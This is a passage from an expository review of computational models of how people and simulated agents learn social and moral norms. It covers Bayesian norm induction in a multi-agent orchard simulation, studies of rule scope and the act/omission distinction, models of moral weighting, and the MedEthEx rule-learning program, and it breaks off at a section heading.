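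Their conclusion that people infer norms independently of desires also goes further than the winning model supports. In that model norms and desires have separate effects, but an observer still has to judge how much each contributed to an act. Participants' ratings of how much the fifth character wanted to move in a straight line rose from 0.55 to 0.74 as more of the others did so, although it had done nothing itself. If participants treated norms and desires as unrelated, that rise would need another explanation, perhaps that they expected members of a group to share tastes.

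A newcomer also has to learn whom a norm applies to. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults an island where two invented groups lived together and about a third of each group wore an item such as a ribbon. A video then marked four wearers from one group as breaking a rule. Participants extended the rule to wearers in the other group 28% of the time when the first group made up 20% of the island's population, 39% when it made up 50%, and 48% when it made up 80%.

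The effect is in the direction the size principle predicts, but much weaker. If the examples are random, each one favors the narrow rule by a factor of five in the 20% case, so four favor it by a factor of 625. An observer who began undecided should then be almost certain of the narrow rule, but only 54% of the interpretable answers limited the rule to the people in the video. Partington and colleagues conclude that people may lean toward rules that apply to everyone. Participants may also have doubted that the examples in the video were chosen at random. In a second study, seven- and eight-year-olds also used the proportions, but five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone regardless.

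Judging a rebuke requires a view of the person who delivers it. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) found in *What people learn from punishment* that observers draw conclusions about the act and the punisher together, so the same penalty can teach one person a norm and make the authority seem less legitimate to another. According to MIT's *Learning from punishment*, participants rated the wrongness of the act and the authority's selfishness, bias and concern for justice before and after seeing the punishment, and their initial beliefs affected how far each rating moved. In the lawn example, if the bystander is known to shout at people for almost anything, and scolds with probability 0.15 even where there is no norm, the scolding raises the probability of a norm from 0.49 to only 0.56.

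## An orchard, a river and five unwritten rules: learning a whole set of norms at once

Tan and Ong asked people about one norm at a time. A newcomer to a real community has to work out many at once, while everyone around her goes about their own business. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) simulates such a newcomer. The newcomer assumes, as people seem to in the tray and litter stories, that everyone shares one set of norms and follows it while pursuing their own desires, so it treats any act against an agent's own interest as a clue to the rules.

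### The orchard

The world combines three games from Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of multi-agent simulations, into a grid with apple orchards and a river. Eating an apple earns a reward of 1, and each action subtracts 0.01 from the reward. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, so agents that strip an orchard leave it barren. The river gets dirtier over time, which slows regrowth, so an agent has to spend time cleaning it.

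Each agent has a marked territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". The territories have no physical effect, so any agent can walk into another's and eat the apples there.

Three experienced agents, one in each role, are certain of five norms. One norm prohibits taking apples from someone else's territory, and another prohibits taking them where too few other apples are growing. The other three are obligations, including the cleaner's duty to clean the river and the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples.

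A prohibition consists of an action and an effect. An agent m breaks it by taking the action and bringing about the effect. For the ban on taking other people's apples, where c is a cell of the grid, these are

action: Move(m, c); effect: Apple(c) ∧ Foreign(c)

An obligation has a trigger, a result and a time limit. For the cleaner's duty, where r is the river, these are

trigger: Dirt(r) > 0.3 ∧ Looks(m) = cleaner; result: Cleaned(m, r); limit: 20 steps

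A cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within the next 20 steps. This condition can be met at any step, whereas the templates for setting a table checked their conditions only at the start.

### Own reward minus expected violations

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call their model a norm-augmented Markov game. A Markov game is an MDP with several agents, each with its own reward function, and the augmentation gives every agent beliefs about which norms hold and a cost for breaking them. If an agent treats the norms as independent, the reward it maximizes is

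R′ = R − Σ P(ν) C(ν) ν(h)

R is the agent's own reward, P(ν) is the probability it assigns to the norm ν, and C(ν) is the penalty it attaches to breaking that norm. The last factor, ν(h), is 1 if the history h breaks the norm and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over all candidate norms.

In the experiments, the penalty for breaking a prohibition is 1. An agent that assigns the ban on foreign apples a probability of 0.4 should therefore value such an apple at 1 − 0.01 − 0.4 = 0.59 and take it. If it is certain of the ban, it should value the apple at −0.01, the same as a step onto empty ground.

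Every agent's reward contains the same kind of penalty. Each agent has its own R and they all share the same norms, so the learner can pool evidence about the norms from all of them. But the penalties are fixed, like the one on the grass, so a fruit worth 3 would still tempt an agent that was certain of the ban.

The agents use one of two shortcuts, because calculating the expected cost would mean planning for every possible combination of norms. With thresholding, an agent obeys only the norms to which it assigns a probability of at least 0.95. With sampling, it draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, obeys them for 10 or 15 steps, and draws again. An agent normally collects apples while respecting the prohibitions. When an obligation is triggered, it switches to planning for the required result, and if several obligations are waiting, it handles them in order.

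### Sixty-eight separate guesses

The learner starts with 68 candidate norms, 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations, and assigns each a prior probability of 0.05. They range from the sensible, such as "if the river is more than 30% dirty and you look like a cleaner, clean it", to the arbitrary, such as "if you are facing east, don't move".

Any subset of the list could be the true set of norms, which gives 2⁶⁸ possibilities, or about 300 billion billion. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan therefore use an approximation that updates the probability of each norm separately. The learner uses the noisy-choice formula with α = 1 to calculate how probable the others' latest actions would be if a given norm were the only one in force, then applies Bayes' rule.

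Suppose an experienced agent stands next to an apple in someone else's territory and must either take it for a reward of 1 or walk past for a reward of 0. Without a norm, it walks past 27% of the time. With a ban that carries a penalty of 1, the two options are equally good, so it walks past half the time. Each walk past therefore multiplies the odds that the ban exists by 1.86, and each theft multiplies them by 0.68. Ten walks past with no thefts raise the probability from 0.05 to 0.96. A single theft lowers the probability only a little, whereas in Scobee and Sastry's algorithm one violation rules out a constraint for good.

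The calculation uses the rewards the learner thinks the other agents have, so an agent's private dislike of apples would count as evidence of a ban.

### What the newcomer learned

The newcomer, an egalitarian, watched the three experienced agents for 300 steps while obeying whatever norms it had come to believe. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran each condition 13 times. They counted a norm as learned when its probability reached 0.95, and they measured recall (the share of the norms in force that the newcomer learned) and precision (the share of the norms it learned that were in force). The table below gives the averages with all five norms in force. Its last two columns are estimates calculated from recall and precision.

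| Steps | Recall | Precision | True norms believed | Other norms believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

By the end, the learner had found about four of the five norms and wrongly inferred about nine others. With only one norm in force, recall was 0.57 and precision 0.06, which again implies about nine false norms. Precision was therefore higher with five norms mainly because there were more true norms to find.

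Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast the 300 steps with the millions that agents need when they learn norms by trial and error. Their learner has a head start in this comparison because it begins with a list of possible norms that includes the right ones, a reasonably accurate model of the world and knowledge of what the other agents want. It also needs much more computation per step.

### Believing too much

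Some of the extra norms come from situations that the agents avoid for other reasons. The learner sometimes inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The experienced agents had no such rule, but they cleaned the river regularly, so it rarely got that dirty. Such a rule would give everyone a reason to keep the river clean, which is presumably why the learner treated the cleaning as evidence for it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call these cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

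Other extra norms overlap with true ones. For example, a wide rule might forbid taking apples from someone else's territory, while a narrow rule forbids this only where fewer than three other apples are nearby. Suppose ten agents walk past apples that both rules forbid them to take. A learner that updates each rule separately raises the probability of both to 0.96. A learner that considers the rules together, and assumes that two bans on the same act deter no more than one, gives each a probability of about 0.5, because one rule is enough to explain the behavior.

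If agents then walk past ten foreign apples in crowded spots, the joint learner's probability for the wide rule rises almost to 1, and its probability for the narrow rule falls back to about 0.05. Statisticians call this "explaining away". The separate learner still gives the narrow rule a high probability, because evidence from crowded spots doesn't affect its estimate of that rule.

Such mistakes do less harm than you would expect from the precision figures. Anyone who obeys the wide rule also obeys its eight narrower versions on the list, and a cleaner who acts when the river is 30% dirty also fulfills the six listed duties to act at 35%, 40% and so on up to 60%. These two true norms alone therefore imply 14 others that count as errors but require nothing new. A newcomer who believed the ban on moving, however, would stand still for no reason whenever the river got dirty enough. Oldenburg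 and Zhi-Xuan don't report how many of the extra norms are of each kind.

### Missing a duty that is hard to fulfill

The learner often missed only one norm, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. After 300 steps, it assigned this norm an average probability of only 0.4. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think the likely cause is that the farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay. The learner often saw no payment and inferred that there was no duty.

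In Kasenberg and Scheutz's SlimChance test, scoring the agent's choices instead of the results solved a similar problem. The orchard learner scores choices too, but the payment duty was still hard to detect. A better learner would distinguish an agent that fails to do its duty from one that has no duty. For example, it could check whether a farmer sets off toward the cleaner and gives up, or pays late.

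### Whether the rules help

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compared groups whose experienced agents followed all five norms with groups whose experienced agents followed none. The groups with norms collected more total reward, and their reward kept rising. Their share of barren fields stayed low, while it grew quickly in the groups without norms.

Cleaning the river made the most difference. The ban on picking in sparse patches had little effect, perhaps because saving apples for later meant eating fewer now. These results show that the rules suit the orchard, but not how much the newcomer's learning contributed, since three of the four agents knew the norms from the start.

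### Passing the rules on

To see whether norms could outlast the agents who knew them, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave six agents limited lifespans. Each role had two agents, in effect a parent and a child. Three agents knew the norms at the start. When an agent died, a new agent with the same appearance replaced it and assigned every norm a probability of 0.05. The agents used sampling, with a new draw every ten steps.

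The ban on picking in sparse patches survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Everyone had to obey it, so a newborn could learn it from five others. The obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps, although a newcomer had learned most of them from experienced agents in 300.

One reason is that obligations depended on role, so a child could learn its own duties only from its parent. Sampling probably made learning harder, because an agent that set out to clean the river gave up if its next draw did not include that duty. If it assigned the duty a probability of 0.8 and needed two draws to finish, it would finish only 64% of the time, and at a probability of 0.5 only 25% of the time. Observers then saw fewer completed duties, became less sure of them and gave up more often. A ban on apples in sparse patches avoids this problem, because an agent obeys it at each step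 just by not taking the apple.

The same could happen to human duties that take a long time to carry out, though people, unlike these agents, can also explain their duties to their children.

### Norms that start from nothing

In the last experiment, three learners, one in each role, started without any experienced agents. Each drew norms at random from its weak beliefs and obeyed them for 15 steps while the others watched. Within 300 steps the learners agreed on some norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tracked this agreement with the arithmetic and geometric means of the agents' beliefs. If two agents assign a norm a probability of 0.9 and the third assigns it 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.6 but the geometric mean is only 0.2, so the geometric mean is high only when all three agree. The geometric mean rose sharply after the arithmetic mean had been climbing for some time.

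Many of the norms were useless. In 8 of the 13 runs the agents agreed not to move when the river was more than 55% dirty, and in 6 they agreed not to move when facing east. (The published table gives these as "0.61%" and "0.46%", which must be proportions, since one run in 13 is about 8%.) One of the most common norms was useful. In 8 runs the agents agreed that egalitarians should clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty.

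The mechanism doesn't need a norm to benefit anyone. An agent happens to stand still while facing east, the others treat this as evidence of a rule, and their own compliance strengthens the evidence. Once they all believe the rule, the penalty they attach to breaking it keeps it in place. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that they can make any set of norms stable by setting this penalty high enough. (Other researchers have argued that arbitrary rules can be useful because they show whether a group enforces its norms.)

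A passive observer who inferred the rule "don't move when facing east" would be mistaken, but the rule becomes true among these three agents because each expects the others to comply and complies too. Still, the agents believe only that the others will follow the rule most of the time, since the model defines believing in a norm as believing that everyone complies with it at least a certain share of the time. This definition describes a regularity in behavior and leaves out what anyone thinks others ought to do. The sense that the rule is binding comes from the penalty, which the designers built into each agent.

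### When the others don't know the rules either

The update assumes that the other agents plan their actions to comply with the norms and that they know for certain what the norms are. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan concede that the second assumption may be false, but keep it so that the learner doesn't have to infer what each agent believes. It is true of the three experienced agents, but false of the families of parents and children and of the three learners who started from nothing. Those are the cases in which duties disappeared and useless rules appeared.

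In the lawn example, the assumption can make the observer miss a real norm. Suppose there is a norm, but half the walkers are tourists who haven't heard of it. About 60% of all walkers then go round, halfway between the 90% the observer expects with a norm and the 30% she expects without one. After she sees six detours and four crossings, her probability of a norm falls from 0.2 to 0.07, and watching more people makes her surer that there is none. If she had allowed for half the walkers being tourists, the same evidence would have raised her probability to 0.63.

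The assumption can also create a norm where none existed. If three walkers go round but the second and third only followed the first, their detours add no evidence, and the correct probability is 0.43, not 0.87. Agents who learn from one another are all like the second and third walkers, but each assumes the others know the norms.

Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, applied nearly the same update to simulated doctors. They suggested that useless norms arise partly from self-supporting groups, which they compared to echo chambers, so they made agents test norms in practice every 100 steps and adjust their beliefs to match the results. In a simulation with 20 agents, the two protocols taken from a real vertigo clinic ended with the highest average beliefs, 0.87 for using three standard diagnostic tests and 0.80 for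 attending teaching sessions.

However, the simulation rewarded agents for following those two protocols and penalized them for breaking them, so trying a protocol could reveal the answer directly. Norms like the one about the lawn bring rewards or penalties only through other people's reactions.

Newer research replaces parts of the orchard model with language models. The agents in the orchard know what an apple is worth to everyone, but the language-model agents in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) share a resource without explicit reward signals. They copy the strategies and beliefs of successful peers and can punish one another. Copying is useful when nobody knows the payoffs, but it also makes agreement among the agents weak evidence that any of them had an independent reason for a rule.

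In *Reading the Room* (2026), a newcomer joins a group of agents with a hidden conversational norm. After each debate, it has to infer what each agent believes the norm to be, a step that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan skipped. It also rates how strongly each agent is teaching the norm and how strongly it is enforcing it. In principle, this would let a newcomer give less weight to an agent that is only guessing. But the newcomer is told that the other agents know the norm, so the test doesn't cover the harder case in which they don't.

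*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the assumption that the whole community shares one norm, but ensures that the newcomer sees at least one member break it and be sanctioned. The orchard experiments left out sanctions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had argued that sanctions both give people a reason to comply and show observers that a norm exists. Their agents already had a built-in reason to comply, so the experiments didn't need sanctions to motivate them, but a rebuke for taking an apple could have helped the newcomer tell a ban from an accident.

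## Trolley judgments and invented rules: learning moral principles from a few examples

The newcomer in the orchard chose among 68 specific rules, none of which would help it decide whether to save one relative or five strangers from a runaway trolley. People can answer such questions, even about people they have never met, so they must have learned something more general than a list of rules. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum explain this by the weights a person gives to other people's interests. Nichols and colleagues study how people infer a rule's scope from a few examples of violations.

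### Weighing other people's interests

By a "moral theory", Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, mean a weighted set of principles for valuing people. They use six, which cover oneself, one's kin, one's group, people with whom one exchanges favors (direct reciprocity), a wider community of cooperators (indirect reciprocity), and everyone. A person chooses among outcomes by their utility

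U = w R + (1 − w) Σ vⱼ Rⱼ

where w is the weight she puts on herself, R is her own welfare and Rⱼ is the welfare of person j. The value vⱼ is the sum of her weights for all the principles that cover person j, plus a number φⱼ for any personal attachment that the principles do not explain.

Suppose Ann's weights are 0.4 for herself, 0.3 for kin, 0.2 for her group and 0.1 for everyone. Her brother belongs to the last three categories, so she values him at 0.6. She values a neighbor in her group at 0.3 and a foreigner at 0.1. If she can give up 5 units of welfare so that someone else gains 12, her utility changes by −2 + 12v, where v is the value she places on that person. The change is 5.2 for her brother, 1.6 for the neighbor and −0.8 for the foreigner, so under the noisy-choice formula she helps them 99%, 83% and 31% of the time. In a trolley dilemma, she favors saving her brother over five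 foreigners (0.6 against 0.5) but not over seven.

This treats the trolley problem purely as a question of who benefits. Many people also care whether someone causes a death or only lets it happen. An appendix to the paper suggests subtracting a penalty for actions that break a rule, but the simulations don't include that penalty.

### Inferring the weights

A learner who sees Ann's choices can infer her weights with Bayes' rule. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use a hierarchical model, in which the learner assumes that each person's weights vary around her group's average and estimates the individual weights and the average together.

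Suppose the learner already thinks that a group's average weight on kin is 0.5 and that members typically differ from it by 0.1. A little of a new member's behavior then suggests a weight of 0.2, with a typical error of 0.2. Combining the two gives an estimate of 0.44. Relying on the group average lets the learner predict how strangers will behave, but it also makes the learner slow to notice someone who disagrees with her group.

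With the principles, the learner has to find only 120 weights for a society of 20 people, instead of 380 separate facts about how much each person values each of the others. It can also predict how Ann will treat a new cousin without seeing them together.

In the simulations, the 20 people formed two groups of ten, and each person had one relative. The learner watched people give up welfare so that someone else could gain more, or choose which of two others to benefit. It mostly saw its own relatives and group. After 500 to 2,000 choices, it had good estimates for its own group but was still unsure about the other one. It quickly worked out who belonged to the community of cooperators, but made more mistakes about which pairs exchanged favors, because few pairs did.

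Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this evidence sparse, but the 500 choices average 25 per simulated person. The learner also knew who was related to whom, had the correct list of principles, and observed simulated people who chose exactly as the model assumes. The simulations show that the inference can work under these conditions, but they include no data from real people.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) applied a similar model to human judgments in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They reported that a limited number of judgments was enough to usefully describe both an individual's values and a group's.

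The 2017 paper calls the group averages norms, but an average is only a regularity in what people value. Everyone in a group could put a weight of 0.3 on kin without expecting anyone else to do the same. An individual's weights can also be ambiguous. Someone who helps a few members of another group may value everyone, or may just be fond of those few people, which is why the paper notes that "Some of my best friends are black" is a classic excuse.

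### Taking on other people's values

A learner can know what others value without valuing the same things. In the model, learners set their own weights in two ways. The first, external alignment, brings their weights close to those of the people they value. If the learner's current valuations of those people stay fixed, the best choice is an average of their weights, with each person counted in proportion to how much the learner values them. A child who values her mother at 3 and a neighbor at 1, and who thinks they put weights of 0.6 and 0.2 on kin, adopts a weight of 0.5.

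The new weights change whom the child values, so she has to recalculate the average. A child who starts with an attachment only to her mother may adopt her mother's concern for the group, begin to value other members, and then take on some of their values. In the simulations, children with a strong attachment to a caregiver ended up with nearly the same weights as the caregiver, and those with a weak attachment ended up close to the group's average. Adding an attachment to an admired, impartial figure made the children's weights more impartial.

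The second way, internal alignment, makes the learner's principles agree with her feelings. Suppose someone whose principles place no value on outsiders falls in love with one. She now values that person much more than her principles imply, so she adjusts the weights on her principles to close the gap. In the simulations, an attachment to an outsider who belonged to the community of cooperators raised the weight on indirect reciprocity. Otherwise, only the "everyone" principle could explain the attachment, so its weight rose. Hatred of one person narrowed the learner's concern.

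Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then simulated many generations, starting with people who cared mainly about their kin and group. In each generation, 5%, 15% or 25% of learners formed an attachment to someone besides their caregiver. When learners chose that person at random, 5% made very little difference, but the society shifted completely to impartial values after many generations at 15% and after three at 25%. When they formed attachments mostly to people they often met, the shift took about ten generations even at 25%. With internal alignment switched off, attachments hardly changed the society's values.

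The paper offers this as a possible explanation of why attitudes to some groups, such as gay people, change quickly. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, gives a similar explanation for Americans' attitudes, which is that people already loved and respected relatives and friends who later came out. But he adds that attitudes changed in many age groups at once, so generational replacement can explain only a small part of the change. In the simulations, a society's values change only through generational replacement, so the mechanism fits May's account better if adults can also revise their weights.

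The paper also reports a "moral ratchet", in which societies that began with impartial values kept them even when people became attached mainly to members of their own group. This follows quite directly from the model, because someone who values everyone already values her own group, so the new attachments create little conflict. The ratchet simulations did not include hatred, which had narrowed individual learners' values in earlier simulations.

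### Doing something and letting it happen

Many rules apply to what people do and not to what they let happen. A rule against breaking promises forbids Ann to break hers but does not usually require her to stop others from breaking theirs. Some psychologists attribute such distinctions to emotion, and others to an innate moral grammar, modeled on the linguist Noam Chomsky's proposal that children are born with principles of language. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue that ordinary statistical learning is enough to explain them, because the size principle favors the narrower rule, which covers only a person's own actions.

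Suppose a visitor to a reading room hears the librarian object three times, each time because someone put a cup on a desk. The rule could be narrow and forbid only putting cups on desks, or wide and also forbid leaving someone else's cup there. In a typical week, readers put cups on desks 10 times, and notice someone else's cup and leave it 30 times. The narrow rule therefore covers 10 events and the wide rule 40, so each example favors the narrow rule by a factor of 4.

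| Examples heard | Probability of the narrow rule, starting from 0.5 | Probability of the narrow rule, if the wide rule starts ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

So the visitor concludes that leaving a cup is allowed, although the librarian never said so.

The experiments gave participants examples of rule violations and then asked about new cases. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the study, reports that participants who had seen people cause an outcome extended the rule to other acts that caused outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent one. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that one example of an intentional violation, rather than three, was enough to produce the effect.

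One example is not much evidence, so participants may have expected rules to be about actions before they saw the example. That expectation could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn it because most rules they encounter are about actions. They call this kind of general belief about rules an overhypothesis.

If so, learning different rules should change it. In the first study, some participants learned three rules against allowing an outcome and others learned three against producing one. The first group was more likely to read the next rule as forbidding people to allow something. In the second study, learning three rules against allowing an outcome had more effect than learning one. In the third, participants who had seen laws that punish accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents too.

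This is good evidence that the expectation can change, but it does not show where the expectation came from, because evidence could also change an innate bias.

### Choosing the examples and counting the cases

The calculation for the reading room depends on how the librarian picks examples. She might object to both kinds of event, as under the wide rule, but notice only one in ten of the readers who leave a cup where it is. Then 10 of every 13 objections would still concern putting cups down. Each example would favor the narrow rule by a factor of only 1.3, and three examples would raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.69 instead of 0.98. Adults probably do notice a child's actions more readily than her omissions, since breaking a plate often attracts more attention than failing to catch one.

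Nichols and colleagues can reply that children have no reason to suspect this, and that recorded conversations are mostly instructions to do or not do something. If so, the learner is rational given her assumptions, but her conclusion can still be wrong. May points out that people often wrong one another by omission, as with unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. Nichols allows that learners can acquire wide rules when they get evidence for them, so his theory requires that children also hear complaints about omissions.

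It is also unclear how to count omissions. The figure of 30 includes only readers who notice a cup and leave it. If we count everyone who passes a cup, the figure might be 300, and one example would then favor the narrow rule by a factor of 31 instead of 4. The experimenters cannot determine the right number by observation, and a person's intuitive count may depend on what she already thinks people are responsible for.

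### Whom the rule binds

The same reasoning applies to the people a rule covers. In the island study, Partington and colleagues argued against the view that people automatically assume rules apply only within a group. Evidence for that view includes experiments in which children hear that one invented group eats red berries and another eats purple ones. Most children then say it is not okay for a member of the second group to eat red berries.

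Some adults extended the ribbon rule from the group marked in the video to the other group. The researchers compared the share who did this with the probability that a Bayesian learner with no initial preference would assign to the wide rule. The last column of the table below gives a further calculation, the initial odds that a Bayesian learner would need to match the adults.

| Size of the marked group, as a share of the island | Unbiased learner | Adults | Initial odds on the wide rule needed to match the adults |
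|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | about 240 to 1 |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | about 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | about 2.3 to 1 |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | about 2.3 to 1 |

The last two rows fit the researchers' view that adults start with a preference for inclusive rules. Explaining the first two would take a much stronger preference. Participants' starting preferences could not have depended on which island they were about to see, so doubts about the sampling may also have mattered. If the video's maker had picked a group first and then four of its members, the size of the group would be little help in inferring the rule.

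Participants also judged a purple, spiky visitor wearing a ribbon. On the island where the marked group was smallest, 42% applied the rule to the visitor, but only 28% applied it to the other residents. A likely reason is that the video had passed over 28 ribbon-wearing residents of the other group, which suggests that they were allowed to wear them, but gave no such evidence about visitors.

The study of 120 children is harder to reconcile with an automatic group bias. When the marked group was small, five- and six-year-olds restricted the rule to it in only 8% of usable answers, compared with 33% for seven- and eight-year-olds. However, these figures exclude the 22% of trials in which the child did not apply the rule even to another ribbon wearer from the marked group.

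In *Is children's norm learning rational?*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2021) had already reanalyzed earlier experiments with 1,369 children aged 4 to 13. They argued that researchers had called children biased because their answers departed from chance, when they should have compared those answers with what the evidence supported. A child who hears only about one group's berries has some reason to infer a narrow rule. By that standard, the children's answers were sensitive to the evidence.

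Learners also have to decide whether a moral claim holds everywhere or only in some places. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols report experiments in which people used the amount of agreement about a claim to judge whether it was universally true. May compares the learner to a child in Australia who has learned that July is a winter month and then sees films in which July is a summer month. The child can conclude that both are right, each for its own hemisphere.

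### Learned or innate

The strongest criticism of these models is that their designers supply the possible answers. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues start with six principles, and Partington and colleagues' Bayesian learner starts with two rules. The evidence on the island also fits a rule that applies only to the four people in the video. When the marked group was smallest, seven of its members wore ribbons, so by the size principle the four-person rule gets (7/4)⁴, or about nine, times as much support as a rule for the whole group. Yet only 5% of the rules children stated were of the four-person kind. Partington and colleagues accept that a learner with equal priors would never generalize, so generalization depends heavily on the prior.

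This leaves the main question open for nativists, who hold that people are born with much of their moral knowledge. They can accept that the size principle helps a child choose between a narrow rule and a wide one, then ask why the child considers those two. John Mikhail, who developed the idea of a moral grammar, emphasizes that people acquire fine distinctions that hardly anyone teaches. His examples include the duty to rescue, bans on unreasonable risk, and the difference between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. Showing that such learning is possible doesn't refute nativism if nativists claim only that it is improbable given what children hear.

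Nichols's theory offers a partial reply. The size principle also favors a rule against intended harm over a rule against all foreseen harm, because intended harms are a subset of foreseen harms. Learners must already distinguish acts from omissions and aims from side effects to predict what people will do, so they don't need a separate moral principle for each distinction. This argument does not explain how children combine the distinctions into complicated rules about negligence or self-defense.

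*Rational rules*, by Nichols, extends the approach to explain why people assume that whatever nobody has forbidden is allowed. Mikhail's theory treats this assumption as part of the innate grammar. Learners could instead infer it if they think that teachers know the rules and choose the most informative things to say. A visitor who sees a sign banning dogs, fires and cycling can infer that flying a kite is allowed. If the sign instead permitted swimming and fishing, the visitor might well conclude that kites are not allowed.

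The experiments alone cannot show whether the bias is innate or learned, because adults come to them with years of experience of rules. Evidence from young children is more relevant, but it is mixed. Earlier studies found that children of three and a half use the size of a population to infer what someone likes, but in the island study only the seven- and eight-year-olds clearly used it to judge who was breaking a rule. May suggests also testing whether AI systems learn moral rules from the kind of evidence that children get. If they fail, that would count somewhat against Nichols.

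Rules also have exceptions that examples seldom cover. Parents tell children not to lie without listing when a white lie is acceptable. May thinks children learn these exceptions partly from the consequences of lying and partly by deliberating. *Resource rational contractualism* proposes that moral rules are shortcuts for finding arrangements that benefit everyone involved, since working out a full agreement each time would take too much effort. On this view, someone can justify a new exception by asking what the people affected would agree to, even without having seen an example of it.

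## A robot that reminds patients to take medicine: inducing ethical rules from judged cases

A child who has learned not to lie still has to learn when another duty outweighs honesty. Nurses often face conflicts between duties. When a patient refuses medicine, a nurse should respect his decision but also protect him from harm. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have built programs that learn to settle these conflicts from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases.

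In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) begin with the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, each of which binds a person unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross left people to judge by intuition which duty is stronger, and the paper objects that anyone could then justify whatever they felt like doing. Their program MedEthEx learned a decision rule for one medical dilemma. EthEl later applied the method to reminding patients to take medicine, and ethicists can use GenEth, a general tool, to build rules for other dilemmas.

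### Turning a refusal into numbers

In MedEthEx's dilemma, a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health professional recommended. The professional can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are to prevent harm, improve the patient's life and respect their autonomy. An ethicist scores how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

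Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't, for example because the patient is depressed or misinformed. For each duty, the program subtracts the worse action's score from the better action's. A positive difference means the duty favors the action the ethicists chose.

| Case | Verdict | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
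| A patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A patient with a virus refuses a drug that would only ease symptoms, because he believes false rumors about it | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he is cancer-free | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
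| A patient refuses simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently out of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Swapping the two actions reverses the signs and gives a negative example, a comparison the rule must reject. The four cases therefore provide eight examples.

### Inducing the rule by hand

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming (ILP), which learns general if-then rules from labeled examples and background facts written in logic. The rule it learns states when one action is preferable to another. It consists of clauses that each set a minimum for each of the three differences, and an action is preferable if it satisfies at least one clause.

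*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a search that starts with the most general rule, which makes every action preferable to every other. This rule covers all eight examples, including the four it should exclude. The program raises the minimums until the rule excludes those four. If this also excludes a positive example, the program adds another clause to cover it.

The negative examples, in the order harm, benefit, autonomy, are (4, 4, −3), (0, 2, −2), (−2, −2, 2) and (0, −4, 2). A minimum of 3 on autonomy excludes all of them but leaves only the antibiotic case. To cover the cancer case, a second clause has to allow −2 on autonomy. That excludes only the first negative example, but the other three have harm differences of 0 or less, so a minimum of 1 on harm excludes them. For the surgery case, a minimum of 3 on benefit does the same job. The virus case needs all three minimums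 at once. The result is:

- autonomy at least 3;
- harm at least 1 and autonomy at least −2;
- benefit at least 3 and autonomy at least −2;
- harm at least −1, benefit at least −3 and autonomy at least −1.

Under the four clauses that MedEthEx learned, the professional should accept any fully autonomous refusal. If the refusal is less than fully autonomous, she should try again to change the patient's mind when the refusal would cause any harm or make the patient lose a large benefit.

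The dilemma has 18 possible cases, which combine three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. The rule was learned from four of them, and in the other 14 it gives the answers that Anderson and colleagues consider correct. However, both those answers and the training verdicts rest on the intuitions of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and of the project's own ethicist.

The four cases were also unusually informative. The surgery case is the only one of the 18 that combines no harm, a large benefit and impaired autonomy, and its verdict cannot be inferred from the other 17. Four cases drawn at random would include it only 22% of the time. So an ethicist who knows where the difficult boundaries are supplies much of the information by choosing the cases.

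### Reminding, waiting or telling a nurse

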